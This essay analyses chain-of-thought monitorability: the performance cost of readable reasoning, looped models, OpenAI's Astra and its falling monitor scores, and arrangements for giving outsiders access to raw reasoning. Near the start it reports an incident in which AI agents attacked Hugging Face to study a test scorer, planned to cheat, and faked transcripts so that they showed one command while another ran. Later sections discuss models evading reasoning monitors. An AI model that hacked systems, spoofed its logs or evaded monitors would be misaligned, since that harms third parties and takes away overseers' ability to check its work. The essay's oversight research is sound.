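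Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face to look for records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked.

OpenAI initially reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to understand the scorer. Guarding the solutions more closely would not have stopped agents that had already calculated the flags.

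The raw reasoning helped investigators answer questions that they could not have answered from a list of actions. It showed that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. It also showed that the agents who wanted to tamper with their transcripts were trying to fool the automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff, at least in the cases the investigators saw.

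Reasoning also helped expose false records. Some agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such fakes. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that prints the word "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The agent then accurately noted in its reasoning that the trick had worked. The investigators found only small tests like this one, but they could not rule out subtler fakes.

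The agents did not seem to try to fake their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it too. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest it may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought, so the models had no reason to disguise it from a scorer. If that is right, the rule against training on reasoning helped preserve the evidence the investigators needed.

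The investigators couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. If that model had reasoned internally instead of in text, they would have had to rely on its messages and on a record of actions that some agents had partly falsified. But the messages revealed a great deal, including many of the plans to cheat, so it is hard to say how much the raw reasoning added.

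The reasoning was also hard to interpret. The AI agents that read most of the transcripts for the investigators often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description. The AI-written analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

Even with these limits, the investigation is a strong reason for a developer to keep its models' reasoning in text. It is a much weaker reason to publish that text, because OpenAI's staff could have read the transcripts without showing them to anyone else.

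### Options between secrecy and publication

A developer can give different people different amounts of access. Asimov's Addendum proposes showing businesses that use AI in critical applications the full reasoning, giving safety researchers enough data to check their methods, and letting regulators audit decisions.

Anthropic has offered full reasoning to some businesses. In April 2026, its documentation invited customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models "in rare cases" to contact its sales team. By September, the invitation no longer appeared in its *Extended thinking* documentation, though the company may still make such arrangements privately.

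This kind of access addresses the objections about private instructions and harmful passages, because a business customer can handle both itself. It also lets the customer find out why the model made a mistake on a task.

Copying is harder to prevent, because a large customer could easily collect 10,000 responses, as many as Zhang and colleagues used in their experiment with GPT-5 mini. The developer would have to rely on a contract that forbids training on the text, and choose customers against whom it could enforce that contract. This would be easier with an established hospital or bank than with an anonymous account.

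A narrower arrangement would release reasoning only after something had gone wrong. If a software agent deleted the wrong files, an Anthropic customer could send back its encrypted copy of the agent's chain of thought from that incident, which Anthropic's servers can decrypt, and ask to read it. A few dozen chains of thought a month would be of little use for training a rival model. Checking them for harmful passages would take staff time, but the developer would not have to trust every large customer with thousands of them.

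Developers have already given vetted researchers access to their best models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that began in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities and how they monitored the models.

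This access is better evidence that developers have a choice than the display policies are, because the four developers involved compete directly and had strong reasons to protect their models. Neither competition nor the presence of harmful text stopped them from showing raw reasoning to an outsider they trusted. Such access also lets outsiders test whether summaries are accurate, which requires both the summary and the original. But only a few organisations get it, and other researchers still have to work mainly with open-weight models.

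An independent body could also read the reasoning and publish only its conclusions. This would suit questions a company considers too sensitive to answer in full, such as how its training affects the chain of thought. Keeping the text private would prevent rivals from training on it and the public from misusing it. However, the public would have to trust the body, and the Hugging Face investigation shows how much that trust depends on the terms of access.

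OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and twice invited them back when they found gaps in the data. It did not pay them, but they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators could state at the top of the report whether they thought anything important was missing. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text said so.

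OpenAI also limited the published report to thirty raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property. The investigators had included more than a hundred in their private report, so they paraphrased some of the others. Fear of distillation can't explain the limit, because the excerpts were so few and so short. They might have revealed something else, such as how OpenAI trains its models to reason, but readers cannot judge whether that was a real danger.

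Voluntary access can influence investigators in less obvious ways. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, criticized only OpenAI, for demanding "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted a neutral investigator with editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has to American transport accidents. If companies would not grant this voluntarily, the reader thought legislation should require it for sufficiently serious incidents.

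The agreed scope left out several important questions, including how the agents' behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Trade secrets are a stronger reason to withhold details of a model's training from the public than from investigators, who could study the training and publish only their conclusions.

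## How much performance readable reasoning costs

The more readable reasoning reduces a model's performance, the stronger a developer's claim that competition left it no choice but to give it up. A developer that insisted on readable reasoning could lose most of its customers if its model fell far behind rivals as a result. But if performance didn't suffer at all, competition could not force anyone to give up readable reasoning.

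The trade-off between readability and performance matters mainly for unwritten reasoning, since a developer that withholds text has already used the compute to produce it. The decisions that affect this trade-off come earlier, when the developer chooses how big to make the model, how long to let it write, whether to loop its layers and what to reward in training.

### The monitorability tax

The monitorability tax is the performance, speed or money that a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning monitorable. A developer can pay it in several ways:

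- The model solves fewer problems with the same amount of computing.
- The model needs more computing to solve the same problems.
- Users wait longer, because the model writes its reasoning one token at a time.
- The developer does without training methods that would improve the model but damage its chain of thought.

One such method is the penalty for thoughts of cheating that OpenAI tested in March 2025. It led the model to solve more tasks honestly, so a developer that rules it out to protect the chain of thought gives up that improvement.

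Developers can often reduce one of these drawbacks by accepting more of another, for instance by using more computing power to recover lost accuracy. A figure for the tax therefore means little unless the other drawbacks are reported with it.

### How OpenAI scored monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI published a study that measured part of this tax. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, used 13 evaluations with 24 test environments in total. They scored each model by how well a monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, could detect a given property of its behaviour:

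monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of cases of misbehavior the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases it passes. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and passes 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. The researchers avoided plain accuracy because it changes with how often a model misbehaves, which would make comparisons between models unfair.

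The evaluations use three methods to establish what the model actually did. Some set an impossible programming task, so a model that passes the tests must have cheated. Others use mathematics and physics problems that experts believe can be solved only with certain theorems, and check whether the monitor can find one of those theorems in the reasoning. The rest change the question, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.

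The hint tests are hard to score because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it picks that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must then account for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, or 71% of the matching answers, so a monitor that flags 71% of them gets the maximum detection score. But in the researchers' own example with these numbers, the hint caused 94% of the matching answers, so this generous scoring would let a monitor miss about a quarter of the real cases and still get the maximum score.

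With this method, Guan and colleagues found that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that read only the actions and final answers. Long reasoning helped less when misbehaviour took little thought. In one set of tests, the models' tools were broken, and a model could misbehave just by claiming it had done the task. Some models did so without any sign of it in their reasoning.

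### Replacing a large model with a smaller one

A larger model does more computing for each token, so it may need to write less to solve the same problem. To see how much this affects monitoring, OpenAI trained a set of models, varying the amount of computing used in their initial training by up to a factor of 100. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that were equally capable.

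OpenAI found that a developer could generally replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model could be similarly capable and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computing in total. All the figures in the table, including the prices, are invented to illustrate this tradeoff.

| | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Waiting time | Tasks solved | Monitorability |
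|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | $10 | 2,000 | 2 cents | 40 seconds | 70% | 0.50 |
| Smaller model, long reasoning | $2 | 15,000 | 3 cents | 100 seconds | 70% | 0.80 |
| Large model, slightly longer reasoning | $10 | 3,000 | 3 cents | 60 seconds | 73% | 0.55 |

The smaller model costs a fifth as much per token but writes 7.5 times as many tokens, so each task costs three cents instead of two. If the developer would otherwise run the large model briefly, the tax is one cent and an extra minute per task. If it would otherwise spend three cents per task on the large model, the tax is three percentage points of accuracy and an extra 40 seconds. OpenAI uses "tax" for both the extra computing and the lost capability, and describes the lost capability as small.

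An extra cent per query would hardly matter to a law firm that uses a model to review contracts, but it would add up to $10 million a day for a company that answers a billion search queries daily. The pressure to give up readable reasoning is therefore likely to differ between products, and a developer could pay for readable reasoning only in risky work, such as running software agents.

The study has several limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model did not fit the trend, perhaps by chance. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, and the comparison ignored waiting time. Replacing a larger model with a smaller one also works only if the smaller model can catch up by thinking longer. On the hardest problems, where the largest model already needs to reason at length, there may be no smaller model that can find the solution, however long it thinks. Developers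 also compete to have the best model on those problems.

OpenAI wrote that accepting this tax might become necessary as models improve and customers use them for higher-stakes work. Guan and colleagues note that developers currently choose a model's reasoning effort when they deploy it. Both statements support the view that developers have some freedom, at least for work that doesn't need the largest model.

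Part of the tax may also be avoidable. After a model answered, the researchers asked it follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and let the monitor read the new chain of thought as well. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. A developer could limit the follow-ups to suspicious cases. If those made up one task in a hundred and each follow-up cost as much as the original task, the developer's computing bill would rise by 1%. The researchers tried only a few kinds of question and call the results preliminary.

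### What looping has gained

All the models in OpenAI's comparison wrote out their reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much performance a developer would lose by refusing to build models that reason more internally. The best public evidence on that comes from looped models, which run the same layers several times before producing each token.

A looped model compares much better with an ordinary model of the same size than with one that does the same amount of computing. Four loops take about four times as much computing as one, and a developer could use that computing for a bigger ordinary model instead. The table shows these comparisons for three looped models: Huginn, Ouro (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*) and Loopie (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Loop the Loopies!*). The figures for extra computing are rough estimates based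 on the models' sizes and loop counts.

| Looped model | Loops | Ordinary model for comparison | Computing per token, relative to the ordinary model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (3.5 billion parameters) | 32 on average | The same eight layers, run once and trained on the same data | About 16 times | 10% against 2% on school mathematics |
| Ouro (1.4 and 2.6 billion) | 4 | Published models with 4 and 8 billion parameters | About 1.3 to 1.4 times | About equal on most tests |
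| Loopie (20 billion) | 2 | A 30-billion-parameter model trained for the same time | About 1.4 times | Ahead after about 600 billion tokens of training |

In every case, the looped model did more arithmetic per token than the model it was compared with. Huginn's result shows that looping makes a small network much more capable, but not that it is the best use of the computation. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took nearly as much arithmetic per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues say the fair comparison is a model with 112 billion parameters, a figure they get by multiplying all 3.5 billion of Huginn's parameters by 32. That is probably too high, since Huginn repeats only about 1.5 billion of them.

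Huginn's loops also did not replace written reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports a test in which researchers stopped the model from writing out its steps on school mathematics problems. Adding more loops did not make up for the missing steps. Huginn solved up to 38% of the problems when it wrote out its steps, significantly more than with loops alone.

Ouro's main advantage is that it saves memory. A 2.6-billion-parameter model that matches one with 8 billion is useful on a phone, but with four loops it does about as much arithmetic as a model with 10.4 billion. In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models stored about the same amount of factual knowledge, roughly two bits per parameter. The looped models were better at combining facts, such as when an answer depended on several in a row. Loops might therefore help more on reasoning tasks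 than on average, which could make developers reluctant to give them up.

### Looped models at equal cost

In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) compared looped and ordinary models that did the same amount of arithmetic. They trained 116 small models that each ran 20 layers per token. The ordinary models had 20 different layers, while the looped ones had two input layers, two output layers and a repeated block in between. The block had eight layers if it ran twice, four if it ran four times and two if it ran eight times.

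They then estimated how many parameters an ordinary model would need to do as well as each looped one:

equivalent parameters = parameters used once + *r*^φ × parameters in the repeated block,

where *r* is the number of loops and φ measures how much each loop is worth. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks. If it were 0, the extra loops would add nothing. The researchers measured 0.46. Running a block four times was therefore worth about 1.9 different blocks, although it cost as much as four. Eight loops were worth about 2.6 blocks and cost as much as eight. In one example, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops performed like an ordinary model with 580 million but cost as much to train as one with a billion.

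The ordinary models predicted text better than the looped ones when given the same amount of computing, and their lead grew with the number of loops. When the researchers trained a four-loop model with about 20 times as much computing as their largest regular runs, it trailed by about as much as before. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports a similar result. Its 24-layer model with three loops beat an ordinary 24-layer model by up to 5.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but lost to a 72-layer model that did the same amount of computing per token.

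A developer would have lost no performance by choosing not to loop in these experiments. An ordinary 20-layer model predicted text better than the looped models and had about as many layers in which to reason without writing. But the result may not hold for reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier work in which looped models matched or beat ordinary ones on reasoning tests with the same amount of compute, despite storing fewer facts. In their own experiments, the two kinds of model showed no consistent difference on math word problems, and the researchers consider the question unresolved.

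### Why Loopie uses two loops

Loopie is the strongest published evidence that looping can pay at equal cost. Gao and colleagues started from an ordinary design with 48 layers and made three changes:

1. They halved the number of layers to 24 and ran each one twice in a row, so that the model still did 48 layers' worth of work.
2. This halved the memory that training needed for intermediate results, so each chip could process twice as much text at a time and did so more efficiently.
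3. They spent the time saved on a bigger model, with 27 slightly wider layers instead of 24.

The finished model, Loopie, did about 42% more arithmetic per token than the ordinary one, but a training step took about as long. Both models trained on 800 billion tokens. Loopie was behind at first, but it overtook the ordinary model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead. Smaller versions, at four sizes up to a billion parameters, also beat ordinary models that took the same time to train.

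Much of this advantage comes from using chips more efficiently, so it could be smaller for a company that already runs ordinary models efficiently. Running the model for customers would also require the extra arithmetic, without the saving from larger training batches. However, the developer would store a third fewer parameters.

Loopie has little extra room for hidden reasoning because it runs 54 layers per token, about an eighth more than the ordinary model's 48. A developer could therefore adopt it for its efficiency without adding much hidden reasoning. Competition would then encourage looping but not much more hidden reasoning, and developers could still keep reasoning readable with little loss of performance.

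Many loops would be more worrying, but Gao and colleagues found diminishing returns. They compared running the same layers several times with using several times as many different layers, and repetition helped most at two loops. Beyond that, a developer with a fixed training budget would do better to spend it on a bigger model or more data.

These results could change for larger models or better designs. Schwethelm and colleagues raised φ from about 0.45 to 0.65 by giving the model two parallel streams of information between loops instead of one. At that value, eight loops would be worth nearly four different blocks instead of two and a half, and two-loop models sometimes matched or beat ordinary models. Gao and colleagues say that more loops may be worthwhile when computing is cheap at the time of use, or when the model can decide how many loops a problem needs. Many loops might also help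 frontier models on long, difficult tasks, where customers pay the most. The published comparisons at equal compute cannot rule this out because they use much smaller models.

### Keeping the text long and in one language

Making reasoning readable can also reduce performance when the model still writes everything down. DeepSeek found that its models sometimes mixed languages in their chains of thought, so when it trained R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. It reported that this slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek accepted the loss to make the reasoning easier to read, even though it was trying to catch up with richer American rivals. But reasoning in one language can still leave out what a monitor needs, so full monitorability could reduce performance more.

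Long reasoning is probably more expensive to keep. Developers can train models to use fewer tokens by lowering the reward for long chains of thought, which saves money on every answer. In the invented example above, cutting the smaller model's reasoning by a third would save one cent per task, as much as the extra cost of switching to that model. But Guan and colleagues warn that such penalties encourage models to compress their reasoning and leave out anything the answer does not need. When they rewarded one model for making its reasoning uninformative, it did so mostly by writing much less. Eventually, some of its chains of thought were a single filler word, such as "Weasel".

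A developer can reward short reasoning without making it useless, and some long chains of thought are repetitive. The tax on readable reasoning includes only the text that a monitor needs but the model does not, so nobody can calculate it from the length of the reasoning alone.

Training might also reduce the tax. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a chain of thought to keep information about the model's output, without specifying which behaviour a monitor will later look for. The method substantially restored monitorability in models where compression or pressure from a monitor had damaged it, and improved it in undamaged models. If this works for frontier models, a developer could incur part of the tax once, in training, instead of on every answer. Because the method shapes the chain of thought, a developer would have to check that the text had become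 more informative about misconduct and not just better at satisfying the test.

### The measurement that is missing

None of these studies shows how much performance a frontier model loses by keeping its reasoning readable. OpenAI compared models that all wrote out their reasoning, and the looping experiments compared designs without measuring how easy the models were to monitor. The evidence so far suggests that a few design choices, such as keeping to one language or avoiding many loops, reduce performance slightly, but there is little evidence about the hardest tasks.

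A developer could directly test how much readable reasoning reduces performance by training two models near the frontier with the same data and budget. It would build one to stay readable, with a limit on hidden depth and no reward for compressing its reasoning, and optimise the other for performance alone. It would then give both the same long tasks and compare their monitorability scores and their success rates at equal cost per task and equal waiting time. If the readable model solved 69% of the tasks and the other 70%, competition would be a weak reason to give up readable reasoning. If the figures were 50% and 70%, a developer that kept its models' reasoning readable when its competitors did not would be taking a serious commercial risk.

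Training two frontier models for a comparison would be very expensive, but a company that already has a looped model could do a cheaper test. It could run the model with the usual number of loops and then with two, four and eight times as many, after a little extra training for each setting. It could then publish how performance and monitorability change. Running this test on Astra would answer Ryan Greenblatt's question about whether OpenAI could get much better results from the model by using more loops. The company could report relative figures and keep the actual number of loops secret.

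## Whether rising capability or design decisions made recent models harder to read

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra and warned that the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than those of earlier models. The company's report on Astra described a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI attributed the decrease to Astra's greater capability, but some critics suspect that its design, data or training also contributed.

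If more capable models are inevitably harder to read, technical difficulty explains much of the decline in readability, and a developer can prevent it only by limiting what its models can do. If particular decisions caused the decline, the developer had alternatives. The two explanations are hard to separate because every gain in capability also comes from decisions about data, design and training. The important question is whether OpenAI could have built an equally capable model that was easier to monitor.

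### Measuring control over the chain of thought

Researchers track two abilities that could weaken chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring. No-CoT capability is what a model can do without writing any reasoning. CoT controllability is how well a model can change the form or content of its chain of thought when instructed to. A high score on either gives the developer less assurance that the chain of thought would reveal misconduct, though it doesn't necessarily mean the model is hiding anything.

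OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) describes a controllability test with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding a certain word. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply. All 13 models scored low, between 0.1% and 15.4%.

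The models generally understood the instructions. When researchers told GPT-5.2 to avoid the word "XOR", it used the word, noted its mistake and then used it four more times, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The models controlled their final answers far better, scoring between 37.8% and 69.3%.

OpenAI also found that larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their reasoning than smaller ones, though the difference shrank at larger sizes. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced one small model's control score by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI called the low scores good news for monitoring, but it didn't know why they were low or whether they would stay low as models improved.

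Six months later, the scores were much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, covers chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. According to Financial Express, Astra complied in 60.9% of them. The older GPT-5.5 Thinking had managed only 1.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%.

### Why the March and September scores may not be comparable

The two sets of figures cover different models, so they don't show that the best score rose from 15.4% to 60.9% in six months. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists the 13 models in the March test, which include GPT-5.2, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, but none of the three models in the September comparison.

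The best score in March is also uncertain. The Decoder reports 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI reports a maximum of 15.4% for "any current frontier model", which may exclude Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it was already a year old. If a model from February 2025 could control more than a third of its chains of thought, Astra's score is less of a departure from earlier models, and the ability doesn't simply increase with capability.

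Length makes a large difference too. In March, OpenAI reported a score of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking on chains of thought 10,000 characters long, or roughly 2,500 tokens. Astra's score is for text less than half as long, which gives a model fewer chances to slip. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has the same chance *s* of breaking the instruction in every sentence, and that one slip fails the task. For a text of *n* sentences,

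score = (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

If sentences average 20 tokens, 1,000 tokens make 50 sentences and 2,500 tokens make 125. The table applies the formula to the September scores.

| Model | Reported score at about 1,000 tokens | Implied slips per 100 sentences | Implied score at 2,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 7.8 | Almost 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 3.6 | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1.0 | 29% |

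On these assumptions, Astra would score 29% at the length OpenAI used for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which is still far above 0.3%, so length alone can't explain the difference. But the calculation also makes the improvement look less sudden, because scores rise much more steeply than mistakes fall when a model has to get every sentence right. Sol makes mistakes a little under half as often as GPT-5.5 Thinking, and Astra a little over a quarter as often as Sol, so the step from Sol to Astra is still the larger of the two.

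Comparing texts of equal length has another drawback, because Astra tends to write less. A thousand tokens from Astra may come from a harder problem, on which Sol would have written two thousand. Harder problems lower the score, so the September comparison may understate how much control Astra gained.

### How well monitors worked on Astra

Control over reasoning matters only if it affects monitoring. OpenAI tested monitoring separately by measuring how much of Astra's misbehaviour each of three monitors caught. One read only the model's reasoning, one read only its actions and outputs, and one read both.

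When OpenAI did nothing to encourage evasion, the monitor that read only the reasoning caught less on Astra than on earlier models. But in some tests Astra's monitorability stayed almost perfect, and in others it closely matched Sol's. The monitor that read only the actions did better on Astra than on earlier models.

Astra's shorter reasoning gives a monitor less text to read, but this doesn't fully explain the decline. The Stack quotes OpenAI as saying Astra was less monitorable than Sol "across most output token lengths", even for the monitor that read everything. Astra's text was therefore usually less informative than Sol's at the same length.

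Astra's monitorability fell further when OpenAI also instructed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade monitors of their reasoning under such conditions. But it found no evidence that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that the risk is greatest for tasks that need little reasoning.

These tests measure what Astra can do, not how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as Sol, according to Financial Express. This is encouraging, but the count would also fall if monitors missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. For that to explain the whole difference, a monitor that caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour would have to catch only 40% of Astra's. A drop that large is unlikely, given OpenAI's evidence that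 monitors still work when they see both reasoning and actions.

Gizmodo reports that OpenAI promised not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit" but did not define the limit. OpenAI also called preserving monitorability a core goal of its research and said it needed ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

### Solving problems without writing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve without writing any reasoning, with difficulty expressed as the time a strong student would need. In September it estimated about 30 minutes for Astra. No model AISI had tested before had exceeded about six minutes, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

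AISI warned that contamination might have inflated the estimate. If Astra's training data included some of the test problems, or similar ones, the model could have reproduced memorized answers instead of working them out. The institute also had little time and could not finish testing how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent.

A rough calculation suggests how much contamination it would take to explain the whole increase. Suppose that a model with a time horizon of *h* minutes solves a problem that takes a student *t* minutes with probability

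*p* = *h* / (*h* + *t*).

The horizon is the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a true horizon of six minutes would solve one in six of the 30-minute problems. To solve half of them, and so appear to have a 30-minute horizon, it would need to have memorized the answers to 40%. That would be a lot of contamination, but it could happen if the problems came from public competitions. These figures rely on an invented curve relating difficulty to success, and a flatter curve would require less memorization, so they show only that a few leaked problems would probably not be enough.

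AISI tested a mode without reasoning that OpenAI doesn't offer customers, so other researchers can't repeat the measurement. To check for contamination, they would need OpenAI to give them access to that mode and let them test it on newly written problems.

### OpenAI's explanation and the case against it

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that the company could rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's explanation was that its models were more capable, worked in more complex environments, and had better control of their own reasoning.

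More capable models can do harder tasks within a forward pass, so they don't need to write out as many steps. More complex environments might also make it harder for a monitor to recognise misconduct. But models' better control of their reasoning also needs explaining. It supports OpenAI's account if models gain it automatically as they improve, but if it comes from a particular kind of training, OpenAI could change that training.

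Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, also attributed the decline to greater intelligence. He ruled out two other causes: direct training pressure on the chain of thought and changes in architecture, meaning the recurrent depth that OpenAI reportedly used in Astra. He did not consider such changes harmless, however. OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers around the start of October. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, they had been raising concerns that the company might be giving models a new capacity to conceal their thinking. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this.

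The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that capability explains a large part of the decline in monitorability but thinks something else must have changed too. Based on Astra's general ability, he would have expected it to solve five- to nine-minute problems without writing out its reasoning, not 30-minute ones. He knows of nobody who predicted such a large drop.

He also points out that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during training, which conflicts with OpenAI's March finding that reinforcement learning made reasoning harder to control. Public discussion of monitoring is another possible cause. Pretraining data may now contain many descriptions of how AI companies read their models' reasoning, and a model could learn from these that its own reasoning is read.

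He also compares results across tests and across models. Monitorability fell most in tests where a model's reasoning could count against it, such as tests of destructive actions, and hardly at all in some others. Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models, possibly because Anthropic had accidentally let graders see Claude's reasoning. With one version of the instructions, Claude Mythos Preview had more control than the later Mythos 5.1. If capability were the only cause, Mythos 5.1, which is presumably more capable, should have had at least as much control.

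The argument from trends is weaker. It relies on a few models and on an estimate that contamination may have inflated, and a test that requires perfect compliance can make steady progress look sudden. The differences between companies are better evidence. They suggest that training affects control over reasoning independently of general ability, though they don't show how much training contributed to Astra's score.

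The decline may be uneven because a model reveals less when its reasoning could count against it, or because the tests where monitorability fell require less reasoning. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by using pairs of equally difficult tasks, only one of which involves misconduct.

Mowshowitz would prefer the cause to be a mistake by OpenAI, because the company could correct it. If capability alone were responsible, he thinks chain-of-thought monitoring would be unlikely to survive another year unless someone found a way to improve it.

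### OpenAI's November study

On 10 November, OpenAI published a more detailed study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). It measured how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models affected no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. The study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business publication Инк.

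The researchers found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining could do more without writing. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

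Better prediction might improve silent reasoning because human writers leave out steps. If a web page reads "7 + 8 × 2 = 23", a model can predict the last number reliably only by doing both operations in one forward pass. Pretraining rewards the model for learning to do this, and for learning to work through longer calculations and arguments that writers leave implicit.

This finding supports OpenAI's September explanation. Pretraining consists largely of making models better at predicting text, so a developer can't easily improve a model this way without also increasing what it can do with no chain of thought (CoT). In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiled further evidence that the two are strongly correlated, and argues that improvements in perplexity, a measure of text prediction, consistently increase no-CoT ability. draganover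 also calls on all frontier companies to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. But models with lower perplexity are often also newer and differ in design and data, so a correlation across finished models can't show how much of the increase comes from perplexity itself.

Developers also have some choice about how to make a model more capable. OpenAI found in its 2025 work on monitorability that they can let a smaller model reason for longer, though this takes more computing. Инк relates the decline partly to developers' wish to save computing. To that extent, the decline results from a commercial decision, even if the relationship between prediction and silent reasoning is unavoidable.

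Pachocki and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning. OpenAI had said in September that architecture didn't cause Astra's decline. Both can be true if Astra's architectural change was too small to matter much, as OpenAI maintains. But the study makes it hard to argue that capability is the only cause in general, and it gives outsiders a reason to ask for separate figures on Astra's design.

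Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase control over the chain of thought. The reinforcement learning finding seems to contradict the March result, but the two may concern different kinds of training. In March, OpenAI followed a small open model as it learned mathematics, where only the answer mattered. Frontier models train on a much wider range of tasks, many of which may reward following instructions carefully. The models could then learn to follow instructions in their reasoning too, even if no grader ever sees it.

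Model-generated data could have a similar effect. A model trained to imitate another model's reasoning may learn to treat reasoning as text to compose, like an answer. Both explanations are speculative, but developers can alter both kinds of training. They could change the mix of tasks, remove some of the generated data, or test controllability during training and stop when it starts to rise.

The study therefore revises the September account more than it supports it. It confirms that better pretraining makes silent reasoning easier, but adds architecture, reinforcement learning and generated data as causes. It also treats "better control of its own reasoning" as an effect of training, where the September account used it as an explanation. OpenAI's claim that it put no direct pressure on Astra's reasoning may still be true, since these influences can work without such pressure.

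It remains unclear how much each cause contributed to Astra's decline, because the study's summary gives only the direction of the effects. Pachocki and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. In some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitoring, according to Инк. Astra's score of 60.9% therefore can't be converted into an amount of lost oversight. The researchers still expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

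OpenAI's next release fit that expectation. The company reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If the two models share a design, the difference must come from later training or data.

### The UK institute's December report

AISI's report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), provides evidence from outside the companies. In May, Taylor and colleagues had expected the foundations of oversight to erode unless someone intervened, based on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and internal analysis. The institute then tracked the relevant properties in models it tested before release and found that many were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

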